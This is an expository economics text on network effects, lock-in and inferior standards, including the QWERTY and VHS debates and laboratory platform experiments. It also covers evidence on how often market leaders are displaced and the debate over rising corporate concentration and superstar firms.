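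Learning from user data resembles a network effect, because more users provide more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish learning across users, where one customer's data improves the product for others, from learning within users, where it improves the product only for that customer. A music service that learns one listener's taste becomes harder for that listener to leave, but this learning doesn't improve the service for new customers, so an entrant can still win them.

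Learning across users comes closer to a network effect, but how long the advantage lasts depends on how quickly the learning levels off. Suppose a firm wants to estimate the share of users who will click on a link. With 10,000 observations, its typical error is at most 0.5 percentage points. With a hundred times as many, it is at most 0.05 points, but users may not notice the difference. A lead in data is worth more where there is always something new to learn, as with rare search queries. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, conclude that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock users in.

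### Whether the winner is inferior or permanent

The main theoretical dispute is over what follows once a market has tipped. Neither technology in the worked example is better overall, so the winner isn't inferior even though chance may decide it. An inferior technology can win if the two improve at different rates as people adopt them. Suppose everyone values A at 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A, and B at 7 plus 0.2 for each earlier adopter of B. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after, because A's value rises with each adoption while B's stays at 7. If they had all chosen B instead, it would have been worth as much after 30 adoptions as A was after 30, and more than A after any larger number.

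The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that there is no obvious reason to expect the technology that is better at first to be worse later. They also argued that an entrepreneur can profit by organising the switch to a better product. They are sceptical of the standard example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, and argue that success in computer software has followed reviewers' ratings of quality. Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein answered that software success followed these ratings only when the market was wide open, and that high quality was necessary but not enough.

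Farrell and Klemperer trace much of the disagreement to different views of how well users can coordinate. If users can reliably move together to the best offer, firms can compete even harder to become the winner than they would in an ordinary market. If users follow past market share instead, the leader can keep them with a worse product. Farrell and Klemperer lean towards the pessimists and think that entry is often harder than it should be. But they note that case studies make it hard to tell whether staying with an old standard was a mistake, because switching costs are real.

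Lock-in is permanent in Arthur's model partly because no third technology ever arrives. Schmalensee points out that much of the research since the 1980s has treated choosing a product as a single, final decision, which leaves out successors such as the DVD, which replaced videotape. The prospect of a successor also changes what rivals try to build. When users expect the leader to win, a rival gains nothing from a slightly better product, but it could take the whole market with one so good that people would adopt it whatever others did. A locked-in leader may therefore face little serious competition for years and then lose its position quickly.

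## Laboratory experiments and the dispute over inferior standards

In theory, a market can get locked into the worse of two technologies. It is hard to say how often this happens in practice, because people rarely agree afterwards on which technology was worse. Experimenters can avoid that argument by creating a market in which one product is worse by design.

### A head start in the laboratory

The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan did this in *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), named after the standard keyboard layout. Their 80 participants chose between two platforms in markets of four people, with two players of each type, much like buyers and sellers. Players earned more when players of the other type joined their platform, and slightly less when the other player of their own type did. The table shows some of the possible earnings per period, after the platform's fee, in one version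 of the game.

| Who else is on your platform | Better platform | Worse platform |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 |
| Both players of the other type | 10 | 8 |
| All three other players | 9 | 7 |

The group does best if all four choose the better platform. But if all four are on the worse one, a player who switches alone drops from 7 points to 1, so the group could get stuck there.

Each market ran for 15 periods. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was open for the first five, and players could choose either in the other ten. According to Hossain and Morgan's summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), participants "never got stuck on the inferior platform" in 60 markets. Even when the better platform arrived second and cost more to use, it had 90% of the market after four periods, according to a 2010 summary by HKUST, Hossain's university in Hong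 Kong. When the worse platform arrived second, some players tried it, but the novelty wore off after two periods.

In *Competing Matchmakers* (2011), Hossain, Minor and Morgan reported that markets again tipped to the better platform, even where theory allowed both to survive. The two platforms often coexisted when neither was better overall and they differed mainly in which users they suited.

Heggedal and Helland (2014) showed in *Platform Selection in the Lab* that this success is fragile. They repeated Hossain and Morgan's experiment with 48 students in Norway and got nearly the same result. For another 60 students, they changed one number in each version of the game. In the version above, a player who shared the worse platform with both players of the other type, and no one else of their own type, now earned 19 instead of 8. This shouldn't affect a player who reasons carefully, because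 staying in that position was already the better choice. But these students failed to coordinate. The table below shows the better platform's average share in the final market of the sessions that ended with this version.

| | Better platform opened first | Worse platform opened first |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 99% | 93% |
| One payoff raised | 51% | 24% |

Each figure comes from only four or five groups, so the exact values are uncertain. A head start made little practical difference with the original payoffs, but a large difference when coordination was already failing. Heggedal and Helland's explanation is that people repeat choices that have paid well, so an occasional payoff of 19 drew them back to the worse platform.

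These failures weren't lock-in, however. With the raised payoff, 27% of players changed platform from one period to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland also point out that in the 2011 experiments, the better platform got only about 50–60% of the market when the worse one was the safer choice for someone unsure what the others would do.

### Songs of uncertain quality

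Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts found a much larger role for chance in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw nothing about other people's choices. The rest joined one of eight separate groups and saw how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song. Each group's download counts started at zero, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

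Hits were bigger in the groups that saw download counts than among participants who did not, and the hits differed from group to group. One song ranked 26th among participants who saw no counts, first in one group and 40th in another. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. In a follow-up published in 2008, Salganik and Watts showed participants false counts that reversed the songs' true ranking. Most songs that falsely appeared popular became more popular as a result, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

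Participants in the music experiments used download counts to decide which of 48 unfamiliar songs were worth their time. There was no network effect, because a song sounds the same however many people have downloaded it. Hossain and Morgan's players knew exactly what each platform would pay and only had to guess what three other people would do. An early lead therefore probably matters more when buyers can't easily judge a product before using it. A company choosing business software may face both problems, because it can't fully test the software in advance and wants to use what its partners use.

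### David's account of QWERTY

The best-known argument about inferior standards in real markets is David's (1985) claim, in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, that competition had led the typewriter industry to standardise its keyboard on "the wrong system". Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had rearranged the letters on his early typewriter because its typebars, the metal strips that printed the letters, tended to jam. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals soon sold successful typewriters that had no typebars and used a more sensible layout, but between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began offering QWERTY too.

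David's explanation begins with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. Typists' skill was useful only on machines with the layout they had learned. As more typists learned QWERTY, employers had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which gave more people a reason to learn it. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because typists could take their skills to another job. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply but typists couldn't easily relearn, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

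### The evidence for Dvorak

David's claim that QWERTY was the wrong system depended on there being a better one. His main candidate was the layout that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. Their popular article *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes their long search for the Navy report, which ended when they found a copy at an organisation that promoted the Dvorak layout. In the report, fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak for 83 hours and increased their speed from 32 to 56 words per minute, a gain of 75%. Eighteen others took further training on QWERTY and gained 28%.

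But the report measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, but the average of the QWERTY typists' first four tests with the average of their last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The report also did not explain how the Navy had chosen either group. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies. Earle Strong, a professor who later ran a government test of the keyboards, wrote that Dvorak had conducted the experiment himself.

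Strong's test, published in 1956, used 20 typists and found no case for the government to adopt Dvorak. A forum post titled *Dvorak keyboard* quotes a 1949 letter in which Strong opposed buying new keyboards and said he had developed material for raising output on the standard one. If the quotation is accurate, the people who ran the most-cited tests on each side had a preference before they began.

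Three later ergonomic studies found Dvorak 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster than QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis saw no clear advantage in these results. Kay (2011) replied in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* that a standard with even a small advantage should normally win in a competitive market unless something blocks it.

Whether switching to Dvorak was worthwhile depends on the typist. If retraining takes 83 hours, as in the Navy's experiment, and makes a typist 5% faster, recovering that time would take about 1,740 hours' worth of typing. At five hours a day, that is well over a year. Many experienced typists could reasonably decide not to switch. A beginner has nothing to unlearn, so even a small gain would be worthwhile, but only if employers had Dvorak machines. David's mechanism can therefore explain why beginners kept learning QWERTY, even though the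 loss was much smaller than he suggested.

### David's replies and Kay's analysis

David continued the dispute in later papers, including *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999). A central part of his defence was that path dependence means early events affect the eventual outcome, which need not be inefficient. This fits the definition at the start of his 1985 paper, but it does not support that paper's stronger claim that the industry chose the wrong system. That claim is what made QWERTY an argument against trusting markets.

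In 2013 Neil Kay examined how well QWERTY suited the early typewriter rather than the typist, as Galbraith and Kay recount in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025). The machine's typebars hung in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. Kay counted how often a typist copying Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words, would strike two letters in a row whose typebars were neighbours. It happened 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak, about 16 times as often. QWERTY was therefore an excellent layout for the early typewriter, and Kay concluded that Sholes had deliberately designed it that way.

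Sholes's intentions for the QWERTY layout are uncertain. Galbraith and Kay examined about 600 letters and other documents from Sholes and his associates, and found only a few minor references to the layout. They suggest that the partners kept quiet to protect a trade secret, but the partners may have had little to say about it. Researchers cited in Smithsonian Magazine think the layout developed from telegraph operators' suggestions.

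Kay's count weakens the idea that QWERTY was an accident, but it doesn't explain why people still use it on computers, which have no typebars. In 2011, Kay concluded that QWERTY was a near-optimal answer to a temporary problem and that its history supported David. By 2025, Galbraith and Kay rejected David's account. They argue that QWERTY is still efficient because typists can alternate hands on many common letter combinations, and that people could easily rearrange the keys on a computer but hardly ever do. The fact that so few people switch is good evidence that few expect a large benefit, but weaker evidence that history no longer matters. Even with free software, people who switch have to spend time relearning and still have trouble using other people's keyboards.

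QWERTY shows that a standard can last, but it's a poor example of a market stuck with something much worse, or of a firm keeping its lead. Sholes never patented the layout, so any manufacturer could use it. Once rivals did, having learned QWERTY no longer gave typists a reason to prefer a Remington.

### VHS and Betamax

Brian Arthur also used the contest between the VHS and Betamax home video formats as an example of lock-in. VHS won, even though Sony launched Betamax in 1975, a year before JVC launched VHS. It's unclear whether Betamax was the better format. Betamax had a reputation for better pictures, but a VHS tape could record for longer, which mattered to anyone who wanted to record a whole film. Liebowitz and Margolis point out in *Typing Errors* that many buyers preferred VHS.

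Network effects probably made VHS's victory more complete, because video shops had good reason to stock more films in the format that most customers owned. By then, a Betamax owner who switched to VHS would have needed a new machine and new tapes but would have had more films to choose from, while a VHS owner had little reason to switch to Betamax. The contest therefore shows a market tipping towards one format, but not a failure to switch to a clearly better one.

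### From four players to an industry

Players in the platform experiments risked little by switching. In the version of the game shown above, a player who left the worse platform when nobody followed lost 6 points, worth 3.6 Norwegian kroner in Heggedal and Helland's replication, and could return in the next period. A company that has built factories or trained thousands of staff for one technology would have to spend far more to reverse a mistake.

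If all four players in the game move together to the better platform, each gains 2 points a period, or 20 points over the ten periods in which they have a choice. If moving also took a one-off 25 points from each player, switching would leave everyone 5 points worse off, however well they coordinated. They would be right to stay on the worse platform, though an outside observer might call this lock-in to an inferior product.

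Bozzo (2009) objected that the payoffs in Hossain and Morgan's experiment also left out learning by doing and the growth of complementary products. Unlike an early leader in Arthur's model, the platform that opened first was worth no more after five periods than at the start. Bozzo thought an experimenter could easily produce rapid lock-in by choosing payoffs closer to Arthur's.

The experiments also left out some things that help newcomers displace leaders. The new platform had no owner who could cut its price to attract users, and no customers arrived who had never used the old one. We therefore can't infer from the experiments how often leaders in large industries keep their position, or even whether the laboratory makes displacement look too easy or too hard. Their clearest finding is that when people can see that a newcomer is better and can switch at almost no cost, having been first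 is usually not enough for a leader to keep them. A leader in an industry with billions in sunk investment may still last, but the reason would have to be the investment or something else the experiments left out.

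## How often market leaders are displaced

In some studies that follow leading firms or brands over time, the typical lead ends within five years, but in others it lasts for decades. Much of the difference comes from which markets the researchers chose and what they counted as losing the lead.

### Pioneers and early leaders

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, questioned the evidence that the first firm to sell a new kind of product often goes on to lead the market. Marketing researchers had believed this, and many of them used a business database in which almost half of the pioneers were market leaders. Golder and Tellis objected that this database left out failed firms. The database also let businesses classify themselves, and 52% claimed to be pioneers, including several competitors in the same market.

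Golder and Tellis instead used articles and books, preferring those written close to the events, to identify the first firm to sell each product. For 36 product categories, they compared that firm with the "early leader", the firm with the largest market share during the market's early growth phase. The table shows where the two groups stood in about 1990.

| | First to sell | Early leader |
|---|---|---|
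| No longer selling under its original brand | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Leading the market | 11% | 53% |

In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for only five years. People have forgotten many of these pioneers. Xerox is known as the pioneer of copying machines, but it entered the market nine years after 3M.

The comparison somewhat favors the early leaders because they entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers and so had less time to fail. But Golder and Tellis deliberately included categories with famous pioneers or unusually stable leaders, so pioneers in general probably do even worse than those in the sample. Leading a market as it starts to grow seems to be a much better sign of lasting success than being first to sell. Golder and Tellis thought early leaders did well because they committed large resources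 to building the market, which is close to Chandler's view of industrial firms.

### Brand leaders from 1921 to 2010

*Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence* (Golder, Irwin and Mitra, 2013) identified the leading brand in 125 consumer product categories at up to seven dates between 1921 and 2010. Of 500 leaders, 330 (66%) were still first at the next date, according to Tuck School of Business' *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb*. The dates were 5 to 41 years apart, so the 66% isn't a rate for any fixed period. Half of the leaders lost first place within 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of product.

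Market leaders kept their lead longer than average in food and household supplies, and for less time than average in clothing and durable goods. They also lost it much sooner in recent eras than in earlier ones. Part of this change may come from the mix of products, because the researchers added nearly 50 categories of technology-based products that had emerged in recent decades.

First place changed hands 170 times, and a former leader regained it in only 18 of those cases. But these data compare dates that are far apart, so they miss leaders that lost first place and soon regained it. *The Battle to Retain Market Leadership*, in strategy+business, describes the same researchers' quarterly data on 883 categories for 2003–2008. Of the leaders that lost first place, 1,004 regained it within three quarters, and only 219 more did so over the next 13 quarters.

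The researchers dropped products whose popularity had collapsed, such as typewriters and fountain pens. A typewriter brand that lost its customers to computers therefore doesn't count as a displaced leader, even though a platform shift can end a lead in this way. They also tracked brands instead of companies. When Tide replaced Dreft as the leading laundry detergent, for example, Procter & Gamble owned both.

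Choosing categories for their stability has an even larger effect. Golder and Tellis describe an *Advertising Age* list of 25 leading brands from 1923, of which 19 were still first in 1983. At that rate, it would take about 150 years for half of the leaders to lose first place.

### Turnover compared with chance

We can't tell from these counts how much turnover to expect if no leader had a lasting advantage. Geroski and Toker studied the five largest firms in each of 54 British industries from 1979 to 1986, using indices explained in Lima and Resende's *Market Share and Leadership Instability in Antitrust Analysis* (2020). If p is the chance that a firm leaves the top five in a given period, its expected stay is 1/p periods. Their benchmark for perfect mobility is p = ½, so every leader has an even chance of dropping out each period.

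Perfect mobility is a demanding benchmark. If 10% of leaders drop out each year, half of the original leaders would be gone in under seven years, yet their index would still put the industry much closer to complete immobility than to perfect mobility. Davies and Geroski's study of over 200 leading firms, *Changes In Concentration, Turbulence, And The Dynamics Of Market Shares* (1997), found that market shares in Britain moved a lot in the same years, even though concentration was typically fairly stable.

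Sutton's benchmark is a random walk, so he needed to know how much market shares normally move. In his 45 Japanese industries, the variance of the yearly change in a firm's share was proportional to the share itself. A firm with 36% of the market therefore typically gains or loses twice as many percentage points in a year as a firm with 9%, but only half as much relative to its size. Sutton's explanation is that a large firm has more products, so it has good or bad luck with one of them more often, but the effect each time is no bigger than it would be for a small firm.

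The square root of a firm's share therefore moves by about the same amount each year, whatever the firm's size, so Sutton measured a lead as the difference between the square roots of the two firms' shares. If the leader has 36% and its rival 25%, the difference is 6 − 5 = 1, the same as if they had 16% and 9% (4 − 3 = 1). In equally volatile industries, the 11-point lead in the first case is about as likely to be lost as the 7-point lead in the second.

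Sutton then simulated random walks using each industry's record of share changes and counted how often the second-largest firm overtook the leader. The table compares this with how often it actually happened, starting from the fifth year of the data.

| Years since the start | Industries where the second firm had overtaken | Average in the simulations | 95% range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
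| 1 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.2–6.0 |
| 5 | 9 | 8.2 | 3.7–11.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 | 7.1–16.4 |
| 15 | 11 | 14.7 | 9.4–18.9 |

Overtaking happened about as often as expected by chance for the first five years, then almost stopped. The totals in this table are all within the range that chance could produce, but the results for two of the four starting dates Sutton tried were outside it.

A separate test doesn't require an estimate of how volatile each industry is. If two firms' positions follow a random walk, then once they have drawn level, the chance that they draw level again in the second half of the remaining years is one half. Sutton could check this in 18 industries. About nine pairs of firms should have drawn level again in that period, but only five did. A result that low would happen by chance about 5% of the time. Leads seem to have lasted somewhat longer than luck alone would explain, though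 the evidence isn't overwhelming.

The challengers in these industries were mostly the second-largest firms. No new entrant overtook a market leader in any of the 45 industries.

### Technology industries and the rest

Leaders in fast-changing industries seem to be displaced more often. Golder and Tellis found that 67% of pioneers selling durable goods failed, compared with 28% of those selling non-durables, and attributed the difference to faster technological change. Lima and Resende describe a 2006 study of Japanese manufacturing by Kato and Honjo, which found that market leaders were more likely to lose first place in growing industries and in those that spent heavily on research. They were less likely to lose it in consumer goods, in concentrated industries and where the law had allowed cartels.

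But industries vary widely around the averages. In Sutton's data, Japanese cash registers went from electromechanical to electronic machines and then to networked computers, and market shares swung sharply as one firm after another gained a technical advantage. Margarine makers also launched new products constantly, but rivals copied each success so quickly that shares hardly moved.

Market leadership was much more stable in other technical industries than in the cash register industry. In photocopiers, an innovative firm that began in third place gradually caught up with the leader, and the two then shared first place for 15 years. In pocket calculators, the top two firms increased their research and product launches, and both took market share from the other firms.

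The Japanese beer industry shows how much market shares can depend on rivals' reactions. Shares stayed stable in the late 1970s, when brewers competed with new bottles and cans. But rivals were slow to respond when Asahi launched a dry beer in the 1980s, and Asahi rose from fourth place to second. Sutton doubted that an outsider could have predicted these differences from anything measurable about the industries. He concluded that any average depends heavily on which industries are in the sample.

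### The American decline since 2000

In *Declining Industrial Dynamism*, Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2020) estimated how often US firms drop out of the four largest in their industry. This displacement rate rose from 1970 and then fell sharply after 2000. By 2023 it was half its 2000 level, according to Bessen's *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation*. In banking, 14.9% of top-four firms dropped out within four years in the 1990s, compared with 10.1% in the 2010s.

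The year 2000 was a peak, so comparisons with it make the decline look especially large. According to a summary of the research by Kevin Michel, turnover among the 100 largest firms rose and fell in the same way and returned to lows last seen in the 1970s, so the late 1990s may have been the unusual period.

This decline seems to conflict with the finding that brand leadership has become less secure. The two results fit together more easily before 2000, when American firms were also losing their places more often. After 2000, a company could keep its rank even as its leading brands changed.

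There is less evidence for the years after 2020. The bank figures stop in the 2010s and the brand data in 2010, so neither covers the recent growth of AI or the turnover among AI models. The CMA's British figures run to about 2022 and support the same conclusion as the American ones.

### From displacement rates to half-lives

A displacement rate is easier to interpret as a half-life, the time it takes for half of a group of leaders to lose their places. Suppose 20% of the remaining top-four firms drop out every four years. Then 80% are left after four years, 64% after eight and 51% after twelve, so the half-life is about 12 years. At a rate of 10%, it is about 26 years. For a four-year displacement rate d, the half-life in years is 4 × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − d). For American banks, it rose from about 17 years at the 1990s rate to 26 at the 2010s rate.

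These calculations assume that every leader faces the same risk of displacement in every period, but some leaders are much more secure than others. The table compares a group in which every firm has a 20% risk every four years with one in which half the firms have a 4% risk and half have a 36% risk.

| Years | Still in the top four, equal risks | Still in the top four, unequal risks |
|---|---|---|
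| 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 12 | 51% | 57% |
| 40 | 11% | 34% |

A researcher with only four years of data couldn't tell these groups apart, but after 40 years the group with unequal risks would have three times as many survivors. Its half-life would be about 17 years instead of 12. Sutton's data show a similar pattern. The second-largest firm overtook the leader within five years in nine of 45 industries (20%). At a constant rate, about 22 leaders would have been overtaken by year 15, but only 11 were. The narrowest leads had probably ended early, leaving leaders that were harder to catch.

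A leader's risk of being displaced also changes over time. Caskurlu, Hoberg and Phillips (2023) describe technological innovation as "lumpy", with shifts such as the internet boom affecting many sectors at once. If 5% of leaders drop out every four years in a quiet period, their half-life appears to be 54 years. But if a platform shift removes half of them at once, most of the original leaders will be gone much sooner. A half-life calculated from quiet years is therefore a poor forecast for an industry whose underlying technology may be about to change.

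The half-life in the top four also doesn't show how long a leader keeps first place, because a leader loses first place as soon as one rival overtakes it but leaves the top four only after at least four rivals do. The Tuck School of Business article reports that 95% of leading brands keep first place from one year to the next. If that rate held, about 19% would lose first place within four years, which is more than the share of banks that left the top four. The comparison is rough because brands and banks are very different.

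### Software as an explanation

Bessen and his colleagues attribute most of the American decline to software that large firms develop for their own use. Walmart, for example, uses its software to track what sells in each store and adjust deliveries, so it can offer a wide selection at low prices. A small retailer with a good idea has trouble growing because it can't match this. In an article adapted from his 2022 book *The New Goliaths*, Bessen argues that chain stores used to keep costs down by selling the same goods everywhere, and that software now lets large firms offer variety while keeping costs low.

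Rivals used to get new technology sooner. General Motors introduced the automatic transmission in 1940, and every major American carmaker offered one by the early 1950s, partly because General Motors licensed it to competitors. In *Unlocking Frontier Technology*, Bessen (2021) argues that Walmart would gain little by licensing its systems to Sears, because both might lose profit if they competed more closely. Walmart's systems are also hard to copy.

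Two pieces of evidence support this account. Top firms' spending on software rose sharply around 2000, just as displacement began to fall. Bessen also reports that displacement fell only in industries where top firms had invested in their own information technology.

The researchers also tested other explanations for the decline in displacement. The gaps between the top firms and the next tier in acquisitions, lobbying and research spending didn't change when displacement did, while the gap in software spending grew enormously. The top four firms' rate of acquisitions peaked in the mid-1990s, before the decline began. This is evidence against the explanation that leaders simply bought more companies, but a count of acquisitions can't show whether they had started to buy rivals that posed a greater threat.

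Weaker price competition doesn't seem to explain the loss of dynamism either. If rising markups were the cause, dynamism should have fallen most in the industries where markups rose most. Albrecht and Decker found almost no sign of this in industry data on firm entry, job reallocation and fast-growing firms.

Whether software caused the decline is less certain. Bessen and colleagues write in the working paper's abstract that software investment is "distinctly associated" with greater persistence, but in their own summary they write that the relationship appears to be causal. Well-managed firms may build better software and also keep their positions for other reasons. A firm that already expects to keep its lead also has more reason to pay for a system that takes years to build. The timing and the pattern across industries make software a plausible cause, but they don't rule out these alternatives.

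A related explanation is that knowledge now spreads more slowly from leaders to other firms. Economic Innovation Group's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) argues that followers stop trying to catch up when the gap gets too wide, and that leaders then make less effort. ITIF's *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* replies that this analysis shows only correlation. It cites a study of 60,000 Spanish firms in which lagging firms still invested in new technology to catch up. ITIF also disputes that concentration has risen much.

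Part of ITIF's reply applies to the software research, though that research isn't its target. ITIF accepts that followers have become less likely to replace top firms, but argues that this is because the leaders innovate more, which it says benefits everyone. Bessen agrees that leaders' software has improved their products and that their growth is partly a reward for investing in it, but he thinks the software also holds back innovative smaller firms, which slows overall productivity growth. The two sides mostly agree that leaders have become harder to displace.

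The American trend mostly reflects companies outside technology. Bessen estimates that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google together accounted for only 1.4% of US gross output, and his examples include banks, retailers and waste-management firms. A fall in the average displacement rate is therefore weak evidence of how secure the leading technology firms are. The explanation for the trend could stop applying if leaders sell access to their systems, as Amazon did when it turned its internal computing platform into a cloud service that start-ups could rent.

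### Why stock-index tenure is a poor measure

The shrinking time that companies spend in a stock index such as the S&P 500 is weak evidence that leaders fall faster than they used to, though people often cite it. An index ranks companies mainly by stock market value, not by their share of any product market. A carmaker can lose first place in its industry and stay in the index for decades. A company can also leave the index while its sales are growing, if another company buys it or its owners take it private.

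A merger boom could shorten the average time companies stay in an index even if no leader lost customers to a rival. Suppose an index of 500 companies replaces 25 of them each year, which implies an average stay of 20 years. If 15 of the 25 leave because of mergers, only 10 leave because they have shrunk or others have outgrown them. With only those 10 departures a year, the average stay would be 50 years. Sutton chose Japan partly to avoid this problem, since only one merger involving leading firms took place in the 45 industries he studied over 25 years.

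Lists that rank companies by sales avoid the distortion from share prices, but they still mix companies from unrelated markets. They can also give conflicting results. Victor Manuel Bennett, writing for the Strategic Management Society, found that a company's chance of staying in top ranks such as the Fortune 500 from one year to the next has risen steadily since the 1970s. Bessen and his colleagues found that turnover among the 100 largest firms kept rising until 2000.

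## Rising concentration and the superstar firm debate

American market leaders have become harder to displace since about 2000, and the largest firms' share of sales has grown in many industries over roughly the same period. Economists disagree about why concentration rose, and some dispute that it rose at all in the markets where customers shop. The main explanations have different implications for whether today's leaders will keep their position. If they grew because they were more efficient, a more efficient rival could displace them, but barriers to entry could protect them even after they fall behind.

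### The superstar firm hypothesis

The best-known explanation came out of research on wages. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) studied why workers' pay had shrunk as a share of national income in the United States and many other countries. They used the US Economic Census, taken every five years, to calculate the four largest firms' share of sales in each of 676 industries from 1982 to 2012. The table shows the averages by sector. Data for finance, utilities and transport begin in 1992.

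| Sector | Share of the four largest firms | Average rise every five years |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 43.0% | 1.0 points |
| Utilities and transport | 32.7% | 1.1 points |
| Finance | 28.2% | 1.8 points |
| Wholesale trade | 24.6% | 0.8 points |
| Retail trade | 22.1% | 2.3 points |
| Services | 13.6% | 0.8 points |

In retail, the rise was about 14 percentage points over 30 years. But outside manufacturing, the four largest firms in an industry averaged less than a third of its sales, so most of these industries were far from monopoly.

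Autor and his colleagues think sales moved to the most productive firms in each industry, which they call superstar firms. Suppose an efficient firm spends 20% of its revenue on wages and its rivals spend 40%. If the efficient firm has 30% of sales, wages are 34% of the industry's revenue. If its share of sales grows to 50%, wages fall to 30% of the industry's revenue without any firm cutting pay.

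Several changes could move sales in this way. When customers can easily compare prices online, they are quicker to leave an expensive seller, and the firms with the lowest costs gain sales. Concentration then rises because competition has become tougher. Network effects could also move sales this way, as could cheaper computers and software if only large firms can spread the fixed cost of a new system over enough sales.

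The census data partly support this account. Most of the fall in labour's share came from sales moving between firms rather than from a fall at the average firm. Concentration also rose more in industries where productivity and patenting grew faster, which is hard to explain if leaders had simply stopped competing. But these relationships are weak. In manufacturing, the correlation between growth in the top-four share and growth in patents per worker was 0.09, and the correlation with growth in the broadest measure of productivity was about 0.06. Autor and colleagues estimated that rising concentration could account for about half of the fall in labour's share of sales outside finance, but called their estimates "highly speculative".

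Amazon has expanded into many industries, but most superstar firms grew in their main business while withdrawing from others. The largest firm in an industry operated in 13 other industries on average in 1982, but in fewer than nine by 2012.

### A century of rising concentration

Concentration was rising long before the internet. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitised tax statistics on American corporations from 1918 to 2018. Between 1931 and 2018, the largest 1% of corporations increased their share of corporate assets from 70% to 97%, and the largest 0.1% increased theirs from 47% to 88%. The top 1%'s share of sales rose from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018. The table shows the top 1%'s average share of assets by decade.

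| | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 74% | 85% | 93% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 70% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 59% | 78% | 89% | 93% |
| Retail and wholesale | 49% | 44% | 54% | 74% | 86% |
| Services | 46% | 46% | 57% | 80% | 87% |

The top 1% is a much larger group than the leaders of each industry. The United States had about 463,000 corporations in 1930 and 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1% grew from about 4,600 companies to 58,000. Adding many tiny firms at the bottom would push more companies into the top 1% and raise its share, even if no company had grown. But concentration still rose when Kwon and colleagues followed a fixed number of companies, and when they measured the top 1% against the top 10% alone. In older records, the 100 largest manufacturers' share of manufacturing assets rose from around 20% in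 1909 to over 50% by the 1970s.

Concentration rose earlier in manufacturing and mining than in shops and services. This may be because mass production brought economies of scale to manufacturing and mining, while information technology brought them to shops and services. An article from Chicago Booth, Ma's business school, reports that concentration tended to rise in an industry when it put a larger share of its investment into research and information technology. The researchers found that economies of scale matched the century's trend better than globalisation or changes in regulation did.

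A cause that appeared around 1980 or 2000, such as weaker antitrust enforcement or online shopping, can't explain why concentration was already rising decades earlier. It could still explain why the rise continued or was strongest in particular industries. Ma told Chicago Booth that regulation matters much more for a particular product or service than for the whole economy. The century of data therefore weakens the claim that something unusual must have happened recently, but it doesn't rule out weak enforcement as a cause in an industry such as health care.

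### Barriers to entry and markups

The economist Thomas Philippon and several co-authors argue that American antitrust enforcement has weakened, and that regulation and lobbying have made it harder for new firms to enter markets. *From Good to Bad Concentration?* (2020), by Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon, accepts that efficient firms drove much of the rise in concentration in the 1990s, but argues that after 2000, rising concentration came with higher barriers to entry, lower investment and higher prices.

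Europe is a useful comparison because enforcement there has, if anything, become stricter. Philippon and his co-authors found that European concentration had fallen, which would support their case. But an OECD team found that the largest tenth of companies had increased their share of sales between 2001 and 2012, by about 2 percentage points in manufacturing and 3 in services. According to Autor and colleagues, the OECD researchers attributed the disagreement to Philippon's group using a less complete company database.

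Incomplete data are also a problem in American research. Because the census is so infrequent, many economists measure concentration among companies listed on the stock market instead. In *A note on industry concentration measurement*, Decker and Williams (2023) name Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon among them. They found that about 70% of detailed industries have four or fewer listed firms, so the four largest automatically have 100% of listed firms' sales. The correlation between concentration figures based on listed firms and those from the census was generally below 0.2.

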